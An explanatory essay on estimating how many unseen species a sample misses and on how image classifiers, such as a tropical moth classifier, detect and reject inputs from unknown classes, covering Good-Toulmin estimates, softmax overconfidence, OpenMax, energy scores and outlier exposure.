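In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, points out that this question lies between the two already discussed. The expected number of new species equals the missing mass if the return trip catches a single butterfly, and if the trip never ends, adding the new species to those already caught gives the total.

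Good and Toulmin found a general formula in 1956. If the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the expected number of new species is

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

The derivation of the formula starts with one species that appears λ times on average in the first sample. The probability that it is absent from the first sample and present in the second is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the second factor as a power series gives terms proportional to the probabilities of seeing the species once, twice, three times and so on in the first sample. Summing over all species replaces those probabilities with f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. For a single further observation, t is 1/n, and the first term is the Good-Turing estimate.

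Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. With t set to 1 and his counts up to 15, the formula predicts 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species in another two years (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015, *Estimating the number of unseen species*). Eriksson proves that for return trips no longer than the first, the formula's worst-case mean squared error is at most twice the best any estimator can achieve. He also constructs prediction intervals for it, which had been an open problem.

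The formula fails badly for longer trips. With t set to 2, for a four-year return, the same 15 counts give 8,388 new species, although they describe only 435 species. This happens because the formula multiplies the counts by powers of t. The number of species caught 15 times is now multiplied by 2¹⁵, so one more such species would raise the prediction by 32,768.

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted reduced these terms by multiplying each one by a weight that shrinks towards zero for species seen many times. Their best-known application was to the words Shakespeare knew but never used. For Corbet's four-year trip, their method predicts about 106 new species with five terms and about 136 with eight. Both numbers are believable, but they differ only because of how many terms are kept, and for decades nobody had a principled way to choose how many to keep.

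Orlitsky and colleagues proved an error guarantee for predicting how many new species a further sample will contain, and a limit that no method can beat. They measure error as the squared difference between prediction and truth, divided by the square of the new sample's size. If the original sample has n moths and the new one is t times as large, the worst-case error of their simplest method is at most n^(−1/t), up to a constant. For 1,000 moths, this bound is 0.001 at t = 1 and 0.1 at t = 3. At t = 5 it reaches 0.25, the same as the worst-case error from always guessing that half the new moths will belong to new species. Their better estimators do somewhat better, but with any method the largest t that allows reliable prediction grows only with the logarithm of n. Doubling t at the same level of error therefore requires squaring the original sample size, from 1,000 moths to a million.

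The limit exists because some species are too rare to appear in the first sample but common enough to appear in a much larger one. Two forests could produce indistinguishable catches of 1,000 moths but very different catches of 100,000.

Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the rare species. Eriksson, following earlier work, assumes that they follow a power law, and predicts S × ((1 + t)^α − 1) new species, where S is the number observed and α is f₁/S. For the 1,000 moths α is 0.2, so enlarging the sample a hundredfold should add about 454 species. That may be right, but the formula has no upper limit, so its prediction would keep growing even for a forest with only 390 species. Knowing the size of the whole population also helps. With that information, some estimators in Schmitz and Rahmann's tests were accurate for samples up to ten times the original size.

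### When the next moth comes from somewhere else

Everything so far assumes that past and future observations are independent draws from one source. This is doubtful even within a single trap, because moths of one species may emerge together, and a warm night may bring dozens of species that a cold one does not. Eriksson suggests treating each day's catch, rather than each specimen, as the independent unit. He proves that the Good-Toulmin formula keeps its rate of accuracy under this weaker assumption if the size of the catches is limited, but the exact distribution of its errors is still unknown. An interval of plus or minus 2 points, calculated as if 1,000 moths from four nights were 1,000 independent draws, is probably too narrow.

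A change of source does more damage. Most training photographs come from people, who photograph what they notice and can identify, while a light trap in a tropical forest records whatever flies to the light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moths fall into two groups:

| Group | Share of web photographs | Share of trap catch | Share within the group from unlisted species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and showy | 90% | 30% | 2% |
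| Small and drab | 10% | 70% | 42% |

Among web photographs, the missing mass is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 42%, or 6%. At the trap, it is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 42%, or 30%. Although the label set and the species are the same in both places, a perfect estimate from the web photographs would be too low for the trap by a factor of five.

The estimate would be even less useful with the actual moth data. The Central American training set has no singletons because of the five-image minimum, so the Good-Turing formula gives a missing mass of zero, even though the photographs from Barro Colorado Island show 133 unlisted species.

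*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) identifies a related mistake with AI systems that generate candidate discoveries and retrain on the ones that pass a check. Retraining changes what the system generates, so Good-Turing applied to the latest batch estimates how much of what the current system could produce is missing from that batch, not how much remains undiscovered after all the earlier batches. Similarly, the singletons in one night's catch indicate how often the trap would bring in species absent from that catch, but many of those species may already be in the label set.

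The obvious remedy is to sample images from the place where the classifier will be used. If an expert examined 200 randomly chosen trap images and found 40 from species outside the label set, the estimated exposure would be about 20%, plus or minus 5.5 percentage points if the images were independent. The expert would not need to name these species, only to recognise that they were not in the label set, but would miss cryptic species without DNA. If the developers then added the new species to the label set, they could use the leave-one-out argument to estimate the remaining exposure as the share of sampled images whose species was not on the original list and appeared only once in the sample.

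When nobody can sort the images into species, we can use the distances between images instead. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* extends Good-Turing by counting the observations that have no near neighbour in the sample, rather than those whose class appears once. Applied to a network's features, this would measure how often a trap produces images unlike any before, including blurred pictures of common moths.

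All of these estimates need the source of the data to stay the same, as do the conformal methods built on Good-Turing, which attach guaranteed error rates to a classifier's output. For example, four nights of trapping in January provide no information about moths that fly only in July, however carefully an expert checks the images.

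## Why does a classifier answer confidently when no known class fits?

The missing mass determines how often a classifier receives an unlisted species, but not how confidently it misnames one. Many unlisted moths produce high confidence, so a simple confidence threshold won't catch them all. The softmax function and the usual training method both contribute, but the main cause is that a new species often shares its features with a known one.

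### What softmax leaves out

Suppose a classifier knows three moths and produces logits of 5, 2 and 1 for one photograph and 3, 0 and −1 for another. Every logit is two points lower for the second photograph, so it matches all three moths less well. The confidence is nevertheless 93.6% for both. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest logit shows why:

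confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.936.

The formula depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the other two, which are 3 and 4 here. Logits of −95, −98 and −99 have the same gaps, so they would also give 93.6%. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) calls softmax confidence a relative score. It measures which known class fits best, without testing whether any of them fits well.

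Low confidence can be just as misleading. A worn specimen of a listed species could match two moths well and produce logits of 5, 5 and 1, which give a confidence of only 49.5%. Li and colleagues found the same ambiguity in ImageNet, where some photographs contain objects from several known classes. The networks were unusually uncertain about these photographs, and scores based on that uncertainty separated them from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

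Scores computed from the raw logits keep the overall level that softmax discards, but this helps less than the three-moth example suggests. In five tests on held-out classes, *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) found that the largest logit always had a higher AUROC than the softmax confidence, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Inputs that lower the largest logit probably also tend to narrow the gaps between logits, which lowers the confidence too.

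### What training rewards

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one labelled photograph equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. If the first moth is correct and the logits are 5, 2 and 1, the loss is 0.066. Doubling the logits to 10, 4 and 2 doesn't change the predicted label, but it raises the confidence to 99.7% and cuts the loss to 0.003. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it further by widening the gaps between logits on photographs that the network already classifies correctly.

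The total loss is a sum over the labelled training photographs. A confident mistake on one of them increases it sharply. For example, a photograph adds 4.6 if the network gives the correct moth a probability of 1%. Confident answers about unlisted moths don't affect the loss, because the sum includes no photographs of them. Two networks could therefore have the same training loss even if one gave every unlisted moth low confidence and the other gave them all 99%.

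Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits how far the gaps can grow, but this does not solve the problem. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network with weight decay on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new photographs of those classes, but still 80.0% on house numbers and 73.8% on classrooms.

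More data about the known classes may even make the problem worse. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many plausible sets of weights, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed, which left less room for the disagreement that might reveal an unfamiliar image. The classifier became worse at detecting unknown classes. It had become more certain about the boundaries between airplanes, dogs and trucks, but that is no evidence that other classes do not exist.

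Training also determines which features the network learns. In another experiment, the same team trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The training task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. A detector that measured how far each photograph's features lay from those of the known classes had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

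### Certainty far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), gives a near-certain answer for almost any input whose values are large enough. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values (plus a constant).

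The proof takes an input and multiplies all its values by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

α × sₖ + aₖ,

where sₖ and aₖ are fixed numbers. The class with the largest slope sₖ pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. If the slopes are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and the constants are zero, the logits are 5, 2 and 1 when α is 10, and 10, 4 and 2 when α is 20. The confidence rises from 93.6% to 99.7%, and it approaches 100% as α increases further.

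The theorem covers networks with convolutional layers, pooling and leaky ReLU, but not transformers, which contain operations that are not piecewise linear. It also requires that no two classes have identical linear formulas within a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It does not apply to a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope. Temperature scaling does not prevent the effect, but α must be larger to reach the same confidence.

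A more important condition of the theorem is that the input can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs. Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values in images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for the one trained on CIFAR-10, and most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range. After the team clipped the values back to that range, more than 98% of the images still produced confidence above 95%. Networks can therefore be nearly certain about meaningless images within the permitted range too, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

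Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, do not give confident answers for inputs far from their training data. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. When the input is far from all of them, the similarities are close to zero and the probabilities are nearly equal. This would not help much with an undescribed moth, because a photograph of one is not far from the training data.

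### New species are close to known ones

An undescribed moth usually has the same body plan as the listed moths, and the camera photographs it against the same white surface. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, measured how this kind of resemblance affects the detection of unknown species. They trained networks on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species photographed by users of the iNaturalist platform, then tested them on held-out species at different taxonomic distances. They trained every network from scratch to rule out earlier training on the held-out species.

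Held-out species that shared a genus with a known species were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Detection generally improved with taxonomic distance. Lang and colleagues call the tendency to confidently mistake a close relative for a known species the "familiarity trap". Plants and fungi were an exception to the trend, as they were harder to detect than animals from other phyla. The team suggests that this is because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the networks had already seen them during training.

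*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order for the Central American moth benchmark. A classifier trained only on the known species had an AUROC of 92.9% on other moths from the region, 94.7% on moths from elsewhere and 96.7% on species other than moths. These scores are much higher than those for the iNaturalist insects, but the hardest iNaturalist test contained only species from known genera. Tan and colleagues argue that a difficult unknown species lies close to one known species, so its average distance from all the known species is a poor guide to whether it is new.

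Zhao and colleagues also trace overconfidence to unknown classes that overlap with known ones in the network's features. They added random noise to a trained network's weights and measured how much its predictions changed. The size of the change separated known from unknown inputs clearly when the classes did not overlap, but much less clearly when they did.

Confident errors of this kind are common. Chen, Xiao and Fang held out birds, aircraft variants and ImageNet classes that closely resembled the known ones. Their results imply that confidence was at least 90% for about 37% of the photographs of unknown birds, 36% for unknown aircraft and 28% for unknown ImageNet classes. In a field project that sends only low-confidence photographs to an expert, the expert would never see these.

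A better network does not necessarily produce fewer confident errors. When Chen, Xiao and Fang replaced an older feature extractor with a stronger one, the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and classified correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%. But among the unknown aircraft with confidence of at least 90%, the share that passed the rejection threshold also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. The older system could hardly recognise aircraft, so this is weak evidence that stronger networks are worse at rejection in general. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more pretraining reliably improve detection. They tested 14 models with ImageNet as the known classes and set the thresholds to give a false alarm rate of 5%. On average, scores based on the logits still missed more than 60% of the inputs from unknown classes.

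### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer proposed an explanation for why detection works and why it fails for look-alikes. Their work was partly motivated by stream surveys. *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) describes a project that photographed freshwater invertebrates and sorted them into 54 classes with about 90% accuracy. A net dragged through a stream may also catch animals outside those classes.

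According to the familiarity hypothesis, a network detects an unknown class mainly because familiar features are absent, and hardly at all because new ones are present. For example, a learned feature might respond to an eyespot or a striped wing edge. A moth that lacks the patterns of the listed species activates fewer features, so its logits are low. But if a moth has the patterns of a listed species and also a mark that no listed species has, the network may have no feature that responds to the mark, in which case the moth looks like an ordinary member of the listed species.

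Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six classes from CIFAR-10 and counted the features with an activation above 1 in each photograph. Photographs of the known classes averaged about 10 such features, while those of the four held-out classes averaged about 6. Earlier studies had found that the features of unknown classes are weaker overall and cluster near the centre of the feature space.

A second experiment tested whether the missing activity came from the object or from its background. The network learned eight kinds of object, including birds, dogs and boats, and the researchers held out seven others, including cats and buses. They blurred the object in each photograph of a known class, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed. They then examined 857 photographs of the held-out classes. In the photograph with the smallest top logit, the features contributed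 about 7.5 points less to that logit than they did in an average photograph of the predicted class. Of this shortfall, 6.2 points came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit, and 1.1 points came from features that become more active when the object is missing and lower the logit.

The same object-sensitive features accounted for almost all the variation in novelty scores across the 857 photographs. In the photographs with the lowest novelty scores, these features added more to the logit than they did in an average photograph of the known class. A held-out object can therefore match the familiar pattern more strongly than a typical member of the class does. Rejecting inputs with low logits will not catch such an object.

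Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The largest logit, which weights features by their relevance to each class, should beat a distance that uses one weighting for all classes | AUROC of 88.3% against 59.7% on CIFAR-10, and a clear lead in the four other tests |
| Hiding a known object should make it look new | Blurring the known objects cut the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0% |
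| Training on additional classes should improve detection by creating more informative features | Adding 80 classes to 10 known ones raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6% |

The blurring result is the most direct evidence because it shows that removing familiar features is enough to make a known object score as new. The other two results have alternative explanations. Li and colleagues attribute much of the failure of distance-based detection to irrelevant features. Using only the features most relevant to a particular set of unknown classes raised AUROC by an average of more than ten percentage points, but choosing them required examples of those classes. Training on 80 more classes could help simply by making the network a better classifier.

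If the hypothesis is right, a photograph of a listed moth beside an undescribed one will score as known, because the listed moth activates the familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer recommend locating each object first and scoring it separately. That would not help when the only object is an undescribed species that looks like a listed one, and the experiment with cats and buses did not measure how often an undescribed species activates the same features as its nearest relative.

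### When predictions become more cautious

Networks can become less confident as inputs become stranger. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs, including noisy photographs, sketches and product reviews by new writers. The more an input differed from the training data, the closer the prediction usually came to a constant, cautious output. This is the best output for a network that has to ignore its input. For a classifier, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

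Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training aligns the weights with patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues removed the signal entirely at a late layer of their networks, the biases alone produced almost exactly the constant output. Without biases, halving the final features would turn logits of 5, 2 and 1 into 2.5, 1 and 0.5, lowering the confidence from 93.6% to 73.6%.

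This fits the familiarity hypothesis better than it first appears to. In both accounts, unfamiliar inputs activate the learned features weakly. Confidence falls when an input has few familiar features, but a new species that closely resembles a listed one has many, so it still activates them strongly. In the ReLU theorem, the activations are strong for a different reason, because multiplying the pixel values also multiplies the activations that depend on them.

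The digit classifier that Hein and colleagues trained shows this gradation. Its average confidence was 99.1% on digits, 82.1% on handwritten letters, 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 49.2% on greyscale photographs. Letters, which share strokes with digits, produced the most confident errors. Even on photographs, average confidence was nearly five times the 10% that a complete return to the constant output would give. The CIFAR-10 network did not follow this pattern. Its average confidence was 82.5% on smoothed random noise, slightly higher than on house numbers.

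Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Digits that they had altered to mislead a network produced stronger features than ordinary digits and moved the predictions away from the constant output. A network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs behaved similarly when the team added speckled noise. Its estimates rose, perhaps because the noise resembled the uneven skin texture that it had learned to treat as a sign of wrinkles.

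Their results apply only partly to new species. An undescribed moth has no correct label in the label set, but almost all their inputs had one. For example, a sketch of a dog could still be correctly labelled "dog". Two of the datasets came closer by testing unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, but the broader class was still a correct label.

A drift towards caution does not by itself make a classifier abstain. Kang and colleagues compared a standard classifier with a network that predicted the reward for each possible action, where naming the right class earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4)) and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards drifted towards these values and the network abstained more often, while the standard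 classifier almost never did. Because the method depends on this drift, it would probably help little with an undescribed moth that activates the same features as a listed one, since the predicted reward for naming the listed moth would remain close to 1.

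## How can a classifier be made to reject an input from an unknown class?

Developers can make a classifier reject inputs from unknown classes by adding a test to a trained network or by changing how they train the network. Either way, they have to choose a threshold for rejection, and how well the method works depends on how the unknown classes differ from the known ones, which nobody knows in advance.

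### Open space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. It starts from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of training examples with a flat boundary. If the boundary separates photographs of dogs from photographs of frogs and birds, the classifier labels anything on the dogs' side a dog, even a raccoon that lies far from every dog in the training data.

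The team calls the region far from the training examples open space. Let f(x) equal 1 where the classifier accepts x as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where O is the open space and S is a large ball containing both O and the training examples of the class. In words, it is the share of the accepted region that is open space. Open-set recognition then means finding the f that minimises

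R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E is the ordinary error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a classifier uses only wingspan, and the training moths of one species measure 20 to 30 mm. Let S run from 0 to 100 mm, and count anything more than 2 mm outside the training range as open space. A classifier that accepts every wingspan above 18 mm accepts 82 mm of the scale, of which 68 mm is open space, so its open space risk is 83%. Adding an upper limit of 35 mm cuts the accepted region to 17 mm, the open part to 3 mm and the risk to 18%. If no training moth of any species is larger than 35 mm, both versions classify the training data identically, and the second is better only on the open space term. Scheirer and colleagues applied this principle in the 1-vs-set machine, which adds a second flat boundary on the far side of the class and then adjusts both boundaries.

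They offered the formula as only one possible definition, and it does not specify what counts as far or which measurements to use. Reducing open space risk also protects less well against unknown classes that resemble known ones than against inputs as different as a raccoon. An undescribed moth with a wingspan of 25 mm, for example, is not in open space, and both versions of the classifier accept it.

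### Scores from the logits

The simplest tests use only the logits, so developers can add them to any finished classifier. Softmax confidence is the oldest. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, proposed using the largest logit instead. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy,

E = −T ln Σₖ exp(zₖ / T),

where T is a temperature, normally 1. Training on known classes tends to lower their energy, so a high energy suggests an unknown class. Researchers usually reverse the sign, which makes a high value mean "familiar" for all three scores.

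| Logits | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 93.6% | 5 | 5.07 |
| 3, 0, −1 | 93.6% | 3 | 3.07 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 49.5% | 5 | 5.70 |

No confidence threshold can separate the first two photographs, but a threshold of 4 on either of the other scores accepts the first and rejects the second. A confidence threshold would probably reject the third photograph, the worn specimen that matches two listed moths equally well, but it counts as familiar under the other two scores. Its negative energy is the highest in the table because the energy adds up the evidence for every class.

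Liu and colleagues show how the three scores are related:

ln(confidence) = largest logit − negative energy.

For the first photograph this is 5 − 5.07 = −0.07, and the exponential of the unrounded value, −0.066, is 0.936. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for known classes, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful signal. In one of the paper's examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 for an image from one of its own classes and 0.99 for an image of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

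The team tested the network on six other image collections, including textures, house numbers and indoor scenes. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the network accepted 51% of these images using confidence and 33% using energy. Switching to energy raised the average AUROC by only one percentage point, to 91.9%, and lowered the AUROC on two of the six collections.

That advantage almost disappears when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Wang and colleagues compared the scores on unknown classes that earlier researchers had chosen for this resemblance. On ImageNet classes, confidence, the largest logit and the energy all had an AUROC of about 75%. On birds, they had 79.4%, 79.3% and 79.1%. The scores differed much more on paintings, sketches and other renderings of known classes, where confidence had an AUROC of 80.5%, the largest logit 86.7% and the energy 87.0%. Much of the advantage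 of the largest logit and the energy therefore seems to come from detecting covariate shift rather than new classes.

Researchers have proposed many refinements of these scores. One, ReAct, caps unusually strong activations before computing the score. Wang and colleagues found that ReAct gave a well-trained network little or no benefit and depended on a carefully chosen cap. They recommend the largest logit as the most stable choice.

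### Distances to known examples

Another group of scores measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. If h(x) is the list of features and μₖ is its average over the training examples of class k, the distance to the nearest class mean is

minₖ ‖h(x) − μₖ‖.

A common variant, the Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to differences in directions where members of a class vary widely. A nearest-neighbour score measures distance to individual training examples instead of class means. The version that Lang and colleagues tested first scales every feature vector to length one, so only its direction matters.

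Distances are only as good as the features. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared four scores on three pretrained networks without retraining them. One was CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The AUROCs were:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 60.1% | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Energy | 64.6% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.1% | 49.1% | 87.7% |
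| Nearest neighbours | 52.6% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

The distance scores performed close to chance on two networks and slightly better than the energy score on the third. Changing the network affected the results far more than changing the score, although CLIP's training data may have included the classes treated as unknown.

A distance works only if unknown classes fall in parts of the feature space that known classes don't occupy. Zhao and colleagues point out that it fails when an unknown input falls inside a dense cluster of known ones. Lang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For held-out birds that shared a genus with a known species, groups of five networks had an AUROC of 70.1% with the largest logit, 67.0% with a score that measured disagreement among the five networks, and 64.1% with the distance to the nearest neighbour. The disagreement score did better than the largest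 logit only for the organisms most distant from birds, plants and fungi.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) applied the idea of open space risk to neural networks. Its method, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a function that also gives a probability for "unknown". OpenMax treats the logits across classes as a pattern. A photograph of a hammerhead shark normally produces high logits for other sharks, raised logits for whales and low ones for baseballs. An image engineered to make the network classify it as a hammerhead may have a very high hammerhead logit without the rest of the pattern.

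To prepare OpenMax, developers take the training photographs of each class that the network labels correctly and average their logits. They measure how far each of these photographs lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest in Bendale and Boult's experiments). The Weibull comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in a sample. It turns a distance d into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class:

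w(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ),

where τ, λ and κ are constants fitted separately for each class.

When a new photograph arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and reduces the logits of the top α classes. The class in position i keeps a fraction

1 − ((α − i)/α) × w

of its logit. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − w where the accompanying text calls for w, and would penalise typical photographs.) OpenMax adds up everything it has removed, treats the sum as the logit of "unknown", and applies softmax to all K + 1 values.

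Suppose the logits are again 5, 2 and 1, with α = 3. If the photograph has a 0.9 probability of being an outlier for each of the top two moths, their logits are scaled to 40% and 70%, giving 2 and 1.4. The third stays at 1, and "unknown" gets the amount removed from the other two, 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 72% and the first moth 15%. If the outlier probabilities were 0.1, the first moth would get 91% and "unknown" about 1%. OpenMax rejects the photograph if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

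Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early network that named the right ImageNet class about 57% of the time. They used 50,000 photographs of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 images designed to fool the network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the best threshold on softmax confidence did. The test favoured OpenMax because half of the inputs to reject were fooling images, which it is particularly good at catching. OpenMax also beat the 1-vs-set machine, with an F-measure (a combined measure of missed and mistaken identifications) of 0.595 against 0.407.

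OpenMax works only if an unknown class produces a pattern of logits unlike those of the known classes. Bendale and Boult concede that an unknown kind of shark may produce a pattern too similar to a known shark's to be rejected, so they kept the confidence threshold as a second test.

The 1-vs-set machine is now mainly of historical interest. OpenMax is now used mainly as a baseline, and Zhao and colleagues compared their own method with OpenMax and four other methods in 2025. They also report that methods based on extreme value theory often perform poorly when there are many features. The simple scores are still in regular use, and *Open Horizons* compares only these.

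### Training with examples of what to reject

Outlier exposure adds a penalty that ordinary training lacks, for confident answers about unlisted moths. Developers collect auxiliary data, meaning photographs from outside the label set, and train the network to give every known class the same probability on them. The loss becomes

−ln p(correct class), averaged over known photographs, + λ × KL(uniform ‖ p), averaged over auxiliary photographs.

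The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from equal. If the classifier gives an auxiliary photograph logits of 5, 2 and 1, the penalty is 1.30 before it is multiplied by λ. The penalty is zero when all three logits are equal.

Liu and colleagues apply the penalty to the energy instead. They choose one margin for known photographs and a higher one for auxiliary photographs, and use the loss

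max(0, E_known − m_known)² + max(0, m_aux − E_aux)².

With margins of −6 and −2, a known photograph with logits of 5, 2 and 1 has an energy of −5.07 and a penalty of 0.87. An auxiliary photograph with logits of 3, 0 and −1 has an energy of −3.07 and a penalty of 1.14. Training then pushes the two energies further apart. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that outlier exposure does not act directly on the gap between these energies. Logits of 5, 5 and 5 for an auxiliary photograph would meet its objective, although the energy of −6.10 would make that photograph look more familiar than the known one.

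Both kinds of training work very well on small benchmarks. Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and a huge collection of small web images as auxiliary data, after removing any that also appeared in CIFAR. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the network accepted 8.5% of the images from the six test collections after outlier exposure and 3.3% after energy training.

Wang and colleagues found that the benefits of outlier exposure do not carry over to larger problems. On the ImageNet classes most similar to the known ones, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 75.1%. Outlier exposure gave 75.6% with photographs of places as auxiliary data and 72.6% with a broad collection of web photographs. On birds similar to the known ones, it lowered the AUROC from 79.3% to 73.8% with places and 70.3% with web photographs. After comparing the networks' activations, the team concluded that the method's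 success on small problems came largely from auxiliary images that happened to resemble the test images.

So outlier exposure works if the future unknowns resemble the auxiliary data. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) adds that it struggles when the known data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle. In that study, training on random photographs did little to help a detector find defects in manufactured products. A classifier for 636 tropical moths has both problems, so training it on pictures of landscapes is unlikely to help. Photographs of other moths would be a better choice, but they would leave out any species that nobody has photographed.

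Developers can also give the network one extra output and label all the auxiliary photographs "other". The network then learns a boundary around the outliers it was shown. According to *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, the method generalises well if the outliers represent everything the system will meet, and badly if they are a skewed sample. Bendale and Boult had made the same objection earlier. An "other" class can cover the uninteresting things developers already know about, but no training set can contain every unknown object.

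Some researchers have tried to generate the missing examples, but Zhao and colleagues caution that such images may not represent real unknowns. The results have also been disappointing. Vaze and colleagues retrained OSRCI, a well-known method of this kind, with modern techniques. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, was 62.6%, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary classifier that had comparable training and used its largest logit as the score.

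Examples of the unknown class can also come from the inputs that arrive after deployment. Zhao and colleagues first flag the inputs whose predictions change least when they add noise to the network's weights. They use these as unknown examples to train a second detector, which examines the remaining inputs, and then repeat this step once. This avoids guessing what the unknowns will look like, but it needs a batch that contains enough of them, and any known inputs flagged by mistake become false training examples. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the method's settings separately for each dataset, using a validation set that included unknown classes.

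### A separate boundary for each class

An alternative to softmax is to decide separately whether the input belongs to each class, and reject it if the answer is no for all of them. DOC, a method developed for text, does this by passing each logit z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Logits of −2, −3 and −4 give 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02, so DOC rejects the input. Softmax would give the first class a probability of 67%. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes DOC and OpenMax as established ways of reducing open space risk.

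The negative examples for each class are the members of all the other known classes, so training draws a tight boundary only where another known class lies nearby. On a side with no known neighbour, the accepted region can extend a long way. DOC works to the extent that new species resemble the other known species more than the one they might be mistaken for.

For each class, adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL) learns a point that represents everything unlike that class. An input counts as known if it lies far from at least one of these points. A version of ARPL that also trains on artificial outliers had the best reported results on several benchmarks when Vaze and colleagues examined it. After they trained it and an ordinary classifier equally well, the average difference in AUROC across six benchmarks was 0.03 percentage points.

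More recently, Chen, Xiao and Fang replaced the single threshold with a test of whether there is enough evidence to accept the input as a member of the predicted class. The test combines local evidence from that class with evidence computed across all classes, and it weights the two using only photographs of known classes. On birds, aircraft and ImageNet classes, it substantially reduced confident false acceptances without rejecting more inputs from known classes. The approach is promising for look-alikes because it targets them directly. It presumably needs enough photographs of each class to show how much its members normally vary, and the test would still accept a new species within that range.

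### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold using only photographs of known classes. They compute a familiarity score for each photograph in a set not used for training, then choose a threshold that the desired share of scores falls below. With 1,000 photographs and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold goes just above the 50th lowest score. If later photographs of known classes come from the same source, about 5% of them will score below it. The best target rate depends on how serious each kind of error is.

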